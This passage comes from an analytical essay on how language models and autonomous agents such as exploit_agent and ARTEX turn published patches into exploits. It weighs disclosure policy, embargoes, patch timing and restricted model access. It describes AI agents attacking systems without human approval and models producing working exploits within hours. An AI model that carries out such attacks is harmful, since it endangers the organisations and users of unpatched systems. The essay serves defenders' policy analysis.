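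Google did not establish that exploit_agent stole the data, as NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out, and Google did not say how many organisations were affected or who the operator was. Someone could have obtained the data by guessing passwords. The configuration file also calls the software a "pilot", so the operator may have only just started trying it. There is no count of successful attacks by exploit_agent, which did not need a person's approval to attack. The PaperCut files document hundreds of victims, but they show a person supervising.

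Someone running such a system may not pay for the models. In 2026, Mandiant responded to several cases in which attackers broke into cloud accounts and used the victims' access to AI. The fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day. Underground sellers also offer this stolen access. Estimates such as $2,000 for a Windows exploit may therefore be a poor measure of what the attacker pays.

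Google also said that agent tools such as ARTEX currently "trade stealth for velocity". They produce a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces in their code. They also make up details, and sometimes targets that don't exist. This may be acceptable in mass attacks on N-days, because each target is vulnerable only until its owner installs the fix, and an attacker with hundreds of targets can tolerate losing some. It suits a spy badly, who may want to stay inside one network for months. Google expects the tools to become stealthier.

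### What investigators can see

Investigators learned about the PaperCut attacker's methods and about exploit_agent from files on exposed servers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, learned about another attacker when that attacker's agent accidentally shared its home folder on the internet. Careful attackers don't leave such files behind, so the known cases probably over-represent careless ones. Noisy tools are also easier to notice. An expert who uses a model privately to understand a patch and then breaks into one network by hand would probably appear in the statistics as an ordinary human attacker.

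Reports can also overstate a model's role in an attack. Many programmers now write code with AI, so signs of a model in an attacker's script do not show that the attacker needed one.

Google, GreyNoise, Blackpoint and the other companies also sell security products and services, and alarming findings help sell them. In the PaperCut case, two companies examined the same attacker and gave compatible accounts, so their commercial interest isn't a reason to disbelieve the evidence. The evidence for exploit_agent so far comes only from Google.

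The effect of language models on attacks has to be inferred, because nobody can observe the same year without them. If scarce skill used to limit attacks and language models now provide that skill, beginners should be exploiting newly patched flaws, and attackers should be moving on to products they used to ignore. The FBI's description of ARTEX users fits the first prediction. The second has less support, because according to VulnCheck, content management systems (programs for running websites) were still the most common target in the first half of 2026 and accounted for a third of the flaws known to be exploited, a larger share than in the past.

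## Whether defenders should publish less

The PaperCut campaign and exploit_agent show that some attackers now use language models to analyze patches, so defenders might protect people by publishing less. Security specialists argued about secrecy long before language models existed. Most of their arguments depend on how many attackers can use a published document and how quickly, and models may have changed both.

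### What the older arguments assumed

The oldest rule comes from military codes. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher. One is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands "without inconvenience", as *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* translates it. Another is that users can change the key whenever they like, so only the key has to stay secret. Petitcolas points out that the rule does not require anyone to publish the method, only that designers treat it as public while creating it.

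The rule therefore supports publishing flaws less than it may seem to. But it does describe the problem with an unpatched computer, which is safe only while attackers don't understand the flaw. Its owner can't replace that secret as easily as a key. When Linux developers fix a flaw in public without saying that it matters for security, they rely on few people noticing. This is riskier when a model can check every change cheaply.

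The legal scholar Peter Swire began with two slogans that contradict each other. Computer experts say that there is no security through obscurity, and soldiers say that loose lips sink ships, as Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, told a security mailing list. His model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, sorts disclosures by how much they help each side:

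| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

Publishing a patch used to help defenders much more than most attackers, because few attackers could read it well enough to use it. When a model can turn patches into exploits, publishing one helps both sides a lot, and the result depends on whether defenders install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw.

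Swire also argued that secrecy works best against a first attack. Hackers can easily attack a firewall or a copy of a program many times, and Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* notes that his model includes a variable, *L*, for how much they learn each time. Language models make publication more useful to attackers, but an agent can also make far more attempts than a person, so hiding how a program works probably protects it less than it did in 2004.

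Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, rejected Swire's claim that computer security and physical security do not necessarily differ. He argued that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not know that someone has hacked them. This is a problem for any plan to keep a flaw quiet until attacks begin.

### Rescorla's doubts about finding flaws

In a paper that was circulating by January 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether researchers should look for flaws at all. Suppose a well-meaning researcher is the first to find one. If they tell the maker, a patch follows, and attackers use the published flaw against people who haven't installed it, at a cost C_pub. If the researcher stays silent, no harm follows unless an attacker finds the flaw too. That attacker would exploit it secretly for a while, at a cost C_priv, before it became public anyway.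 If p_r is the probability of such a rediscovery, telling the maker reduces the expected cost only when

p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks cost a quarter as much as public ones, p_r has to exceed 80 percent.

Rescorla tried to estimate p_r, the probability that someone else will find a given flaw, from 1,391 flaws in a US government database. The rate of discovery barely fell as programs aged, so they might contain so many flaws that two people would seldom find the same one. Even with assumptions that favoured disclosure, his fitted curve implies only about a 6 percent chance of rediscovery within three months.

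He also considered the possibility that every flaw is eventually rediscovered. Then p_r is 1 and the formula favours disclosure, but people generally prefer later harm to earlier harm. On the same curve, rediscovery takes about four years on average. Discounting future harm at 3 to 12 percent a year makes it count for 11 to 34 percent less, which could outweigh the extra harm from secret attacks.

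Critics doubted the low value of p_r from the start. Cramer (2004) objected to it on the Bugtraq mailing list. Thor Lancelot Simon wrote on another list that, in his experience, other people were quite likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

Models that find the same flaws as one another would raise p_r, the probability of rediscovery, and shorten the time until it happens. If rediscovery took two months on average instead of four years, the same discount rates would reduce the future cost by only 0.5 to 2 percent, and the argument for silence would nearly disappear. However, Rescorla deliberately assumed that every rediscovery was by an attacker. A second honest researcher who reports the flaw does not cause that harm, so many duplicate reports are only indirect evidence of danger.

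Models also affect C_pub. Rescorla noted that attackers who quickly turn patches into malware raise C_pub and make disclosure look worse. If C_pub doubled while C_priv stayed the same, the 80 percent threshold in the example would rise to 89 percent. But if attackers are almost certain to find the flaw soon, the public attacks will come anyway, and not disclosing the flaw mostly adds a period of secret attacks before them.

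In a footnote, he suggested that makers of closed software might avoid the problem by hiding fixes in routine updates, though he was unsure whether they could make those updates hard enough to analyse. This approach looks much less promising now that agents can trigger most flaws from compiled programs alone, as they did in *CyberBinGym*.

### What publication gives each side

Attackers now fall into Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" if their model can use a hint but would fail without it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that another researcher would soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want their whole field to make. Otherwise, every researcher could treat their own publication as harmless because others were about to publish too.

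For defenders deciding whether to publish, the main questions are whether a good fix exists and how hard it is to distribute. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand around the world. A software patch is usually much easier to distribute.

Some computers, however, are hard to patch. Xiao and colleagues point out that industrial control systems and medical devices may have fixed maintenance windows, or firmware that only the vendor can change. Publishing a flaw in such a device is closer to publishing the master-key method. Language models could reduce the work of attacking unusual devices enough to make it worthwhile, though they don't make the devices harder to patch.

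### How exposure depends on patching

Suppose the share of devices still unpatched *t* days after a release is exp(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the average wait for the patch. If an exploit appears after *E* days, the average time that a device spends unpatched while an exploit exists is

Average exposure = ∫ exp(−*t*/*T*) d*t* from *E* to infinity = *T* × exp(−*E*/*T*)

An organisation that patches 90 percent of its devices in seven days has a *T* of 7 ÷ ln 10, about 3.04 days. One that patches half its devices in 55 days has a *T* of 55 ÷ ln 2, about 79 days. The table also shows what would happen if withholding details delayed the exploit by a day, or if the organisation patched twice as fast.

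| | Quick patcher | Slow patcher |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit after 30 days | 14 seconds | 54 days |
| Exploit after 18 hours | 2.4 days | 79 days |
| Exploit after 42 hours, because details were withheld | 1.7 days | 78 days |
| Exploit after 18 hours, but patching is twice as fast | 0.9 days | 39 days |

Mythos Preview took roughly eighteen hours to produce its eight Windows exploits. A defender who patches quickly used to be almost completely safe from an exploit that took a month to write, but loses nearly all of that protection when exploits are written this fast. One who patches slowly was already exposed for 54 days, so faster exploits worsen that defender's position by less than half.

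Withholding details helps least the people who are exposed longest. Delaying the exploit by a day reduces the slow patcher's exposure by only about 1 percent, compared with more than a quarter for the quick patcher. Patching twice as fast would roughly halve the slow patcher's exposure and reduce the quick patcher's by even more.

The model understates both organisations' exposure. It assumes that patching starts at once, but Windows Autopatch sends updates out in stages. Xiao and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview could have finished all eight Windows exploits before the first device on such a schedule received the patch. The model also assumes that everyone patches eventually, which Verizon's figures on known exploited flaws contradict. However, an exposed device is compromised only if somebody attacks it.

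Open-source projects can leave their users exposed by publishing a fix before the release that includes it. With the 19-day median delay in Anthropic's Firefox test, an exploit that appeared 18 hours after the fix became public would expose every user for about 18 days, however quickly they patched. A project could avoid this without publishing any less by holding the fix until the release.

### Anand's case against the 90-day deadline

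Researchers who find a serious flaw commonly give its maker up to 90 days to release a patch before they publish the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, popularised this deadline. In May 2026 Himanshu Anand, a firewall security analyst at Cloudflare, argued that it no longer made sense. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* lists four assumptions that he thinks have failed:

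1. The finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw.
2. Anyone else who finds it will take time to do so.
3. The maker has a comfortable head start on a patch.
4. Attackers need days or weeks to turn the patch into an exploit.

Anand reported a flaw that let people get goods from an online shop for free, and was told he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He asked how many others had found it and kept quiet.

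He also tested how fast he could turn a patch into an exploit. After React, a widely used tool for building websites, published several security fixes, he used the code changes and a language model to build a working exploit in 30 minutes.

His other evidence came from Linux. In late April, a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw it had found with a one-hour AI scan. A 732-byte script gave an ordinary user full control of almost any Linux distribution released since 2017, and Iranian attackers were using the flaw within days. About a week later, the embargo on another flaw, Dirty Frag, ended early. Hyunwoo Kim, who had found it, had agreed with the companies and volunteers who package Linux to keep it secret for five days. Somebody else published the details within hours, before any distribution had a patch, and Microsoft saw attacks within a day.

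Some of these cases support him better than others. The React test began after the patch was released, when the 90-day period was already over. It supports installing patches faster, but a shorter deadline would not have changed its result. Anand's exploit also only stopped a test site from working, which is usually easier than taking control of it, and he is an experienced researcher who was guiding the model.

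The shop's flaw is better evidence about the deadline, since so many people found it independently. But it seems to have been easy to find and exploit, so it is weak evidence of how often people rediscover difficult flaws. The shop had still not fixed it when Anand wrote, and a long wait is hard to defend when so many people know about the flaw.

Jericho, citing the person who published Dirty Frag, traces its discovery to a public code change. Press accounts suggest instead that a third party had discovered the flaw independently. Brad Spengler, a security researcher who had drawn attention to quiet fixes for years, linked to the change without comment. A researcher who goes by _SiCk worked out the flaw from it and wrote an exploit, and said he had no inside knowledge. The embargo failed because the fix was already public and Spengler had pointed to it. A model may have sped up the work,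 but Jericho's explanation does not depend on one.

Jericho agrees with Anand that embargoes are failing, but thinks the problem is much older. At least six researchers independently found one Windows flaw in 2009. In 2023, the firmware maker Phoenix Technologies published its own advisory on the LogoFAIL flaws eight days before the agreed date. On this view, AI worsens an old weakness, so reforms that deal only with AI would miss much of it.

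In an older reply to the fear of immediate attacks, Unangst wrote that people usually get hacked because they missed last week's patch, not this morning's. He allowed that some flaws are so simple that exploits appear almost at once. The PaperCut attacker fits the general rule, having started nearly four days after the first patch. But an attacker who automates the process could start within minutes, so waiting until next week to patch is riskier than it was.

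Anand wants makers to treat every critical flaw as an emergency and administrators to install patches immediately. Installing patches immediately has risks too, because attackers sometimes hide malicious code in updates to legitimate software. LWN describes William Woodruff's review of ten such attacks from 2024 and 2025, in which attackers usually had less than a week to do damage before somebody noticed. Woodruff recommended waiting before installing new versions of software components. A project could delay ordinary updates and install security fixes at once, but attackers would then have a reason to label their malicious updates as security fixes.

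### Shorter embargoes and private coordination

A shorter embargo gives other people less time to find the flaw before it is published. If someone else finds it after 60 days on average, and the timing is random, there is a 78 percent chance that this happens during a 90-day embargo but only an 11 percent chance during a seven-day one. However, a shorter embargo also gives developers less time to write and test the fix, and if they miss the deadline, the flaw becomes public before anyone can patch it. A sensible deadline therefore depends on how long the fix takes and how easy the flaw is to find, and 90 days is better treated as an upper limit than as a schedule.

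Some maintainers have stopped offering embargoes for other reasons. *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* (Brockmeier, 2025) describes how the maintainer of libxml2 decided to reject them. Companies and governments use the component widely, but few help to maintain it. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda recalls telling new members of the Go programming language's security team that they owed confidential reporters a response, because the reporters were doing them a favour. He no longer considers such reports special. An embargo adds to an overworked volunteer's obligations, even if it would protect users.

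A brief private warning can help when a few companies can protect many users. React had a serious flaw before the ones that Anand tested, and its team waited four days before publishing that flaw with a patch. By then, according to CyberScoop, the hosting company Vercel and many other providers had put temporary protections in place. Attackers still moved quickly after the announcement, and some tried to get around the patch. Vercel's staff worked around the clock for at least two weeks.

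Such protections are easier to arrange for websites that share a few large hosts than for software on millions of separate computers. Secrets also become harder to keep as more organisations learn them. If each organisation independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking, there is a 96 percent chance that two will keep the secret, but only a 67 percent chance that 20 will. One participant can reveal the secret to everyone by publishing an open-source fix early, as happened with the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre.

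Private coordination may also protect customers of large providers before a flaw becomes public, while a small organisation running its own server learns of it at the same time as attackers. Unangst raised this objection about Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in encryption software, asking who had decided which organisations would learn of it early. Language models make the objection more serious because organisations that aren't warned early now have less time to protect themselves.

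Madhavapeddy, who found that his agents could work from a rumour alone, wants open-source projects to develop security fixes in private and release software continuously. A reader's summary of his proposals, posted on Schneier's blog, also mentions virtual patching, in which a network provider blocks an attack before it reaches an unpatched server. Providers can add these filters quickly, but attackers may find ways around them.

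### Withholding tests and details

Developers often publish a test with a fix so that nobody reintroduces the flaw by mistake. The test may show an attacker how to trigger the flaw. Defenders can hold back the test, the explanation and the original report while still publishing the changed code.

Mythos Preview built its Firefox exploits without any of these materials, which shows that withholding them is not enough to stop a strong model. But Xiao and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the materials included, so withholding them may still have slowed the model down or stopped some exploits.

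Better evidence exists on commit messages, the short notes that explain code changes. Without them, Pu and colleagues' agent triggered fewer Linux kernel flaws, but still more than a third. In *CyberBinGym*, descriptions made little difference. Withholding explanations probably works best against weaker agents, and only when the code itself leaves the flaw unclear.

Withholding details also deprives defenders of information. An administrator who can't tell what an update fixes may postpone it. Companies that use a modified copy of the code may not realise that they need the change, and people investigating an attack need to know what traces to look for. In the earlier calculation, if withholding details delayed the exploit by a day but made the slow patcher take 10 percent longer to install updates, the slow patcher's average exposure would rise by about seven days.

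Withholding a ready-made exploit makes more sense than withholding an advisory. Rescorla cites research by Browne and colleagues, which found that break-ins stayed relatively rare when only a description of a flaw was public and increased dramatically once attackers had tools. Models reduce that difference because they can write some of the tools themselves, but they haven't removed it, since most models can still trigger many more flaws than they can exploit. Publishing the short exploit script for Copy Fail gave attackers the part that is hardest for models to produce, but it also gave administrators an easy way to test their machines.

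### Faster releases and safer languages

Mozilla now releases small updates between major versions of Firefox roughly weekly instead of roughly monthly. If fixes are finished at random times and go into the next update, their average wait falls from about 15 days to three or four. Users get the same information as before, but attackers have less time to use it before a patch is available.

More frequent releases leave less time for testing and require more restarts. Firefox keeps the disruption small by downloading updates in the background, but a hospital can't restart its equipment every week. Faster releases also do little to help organisations that take months to install them.

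Safer programming languages would reduce the number of flaws that need patches. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving important components to languages such as Rust, which prevents most of the memory errors that many browser and kernel exploits depend on. They also recommend hardware and software protections that block whole classes of exploit. These measures would help people who are slow to install patches, since their devices would have fewer flaws to exploit in the first place.

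Rewriting a large program in a safer language takes years and can introduce new mistakes. Many flaws are also not memory errors, such as the online shop's failure to check whether a payment confirmation was genuine. OCaml already prevents most memory errors, but Madhavapeddy's OCaml web library still let visitors reach files they shouldn't have been able to. Safer languages would probably remove some of the flaws that are hardest to exploit but leave many of the easier ones.

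### Limits on the strongest models

Developers can also try to give defenders a head start by restricting access to their best models. In early April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and vetted researchers access to Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in widely used software. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that early users such as Mozilla, Cloudflare and the UK government were pleased with it, and that banks and intelligence agencies were asking for access.

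Restricting access to the model could be more useful than withholding patches, because Anthropic's other models could exploit few of the published flaws. But the restriction would help only temporarily, since AISI estimated that open-weight models were months behind. After a six-month head start, the slow patcher in the earlier example would still have about 10 percent of its devices unpatched, even if the fix came out on the first day. If the fix came out halfway through, 32 percent would be unpatched.

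Large companies depend on software from small volunteer projects, but those projects are less likely to be given access to restricted models. Madhavapeddy publicly asked for access for the OCaml team, which was using ordinary models. If determined attackers get a model before such maintainers do, the restrictions could leave the least protected software worse off. Giving more vetted maintainers access would reduce that risk, but each new account could also be stolen or misused.

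### What defenders gain from the same models

Defenders can also use published fixes to find other flaws. The publication of Copy Fail helped attackers exploit it, but it also helped Kim find a second flaw, Dirty Frag, when he realised that the fix for Copy Fail had left a related route open.

Anand recommends that developers have models read every security fix in the components they use, work out whether their own program is affected, and check that a new patch removes the flaw. This could shorten *T*, the wait for the patch, by using the same ability that lets attackers' models learn about flaws from patches. A model could do the reading in minutes, but testing the update and restarting the machines may take much longer. None of the studies discussed here measured how much time a defender saves overall.

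PentesterLab (2026) had earlier argued that AI gave defenders an advantage, because maintainers could improve their code every week and break the combinations of flaws that attackers relied on. In July, it compared maintainers, whose fixes can reveal flaws to attackers, to the Allies after they broke Enigma, the German cipher machine. If the Allies had acted on every message they decrypted, the Germans would have realised their code had been broken. But maintainers have less reason to hold back, because a fix that alerts attackers also protects everyone who installs it, and an unfixed flaw remains available to anyone who finds it.

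Fixing many flaws together may improve the trade-off for defenders. When a single Firefox release fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview, attackers received clues to all of them, but users could remove them all with one update. Attackers also had to work out which fixes were worth pursuing, though models can help with that.

How much defenders gain in the long run depends on how many flaws remain. A reader of Schneier's blog asked how long a project would have to work only on security before models stopped finding exploits faster than its team could fix them. Rescorla asked a similar question, whether finding flaws meaningfully reduces the number left. At the fastest rate of decline his data allowed, half the flaws would remain after about two and a half years.

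Models could speed this up, particularly if they keep finding the same flaws, because fixing those would leave attackers who use the same models with fewer flaws to find. A stronger model might then find another set. Maintainers could measure their progress by running the same model on their project after each round of fixes. If it found far fewer serious flaws each time, the published fixes would be reducing the number of attacks that model could find. If the number stayed about the same, publishing the fixes would keep giving attackers new clues for little lasting benefit.
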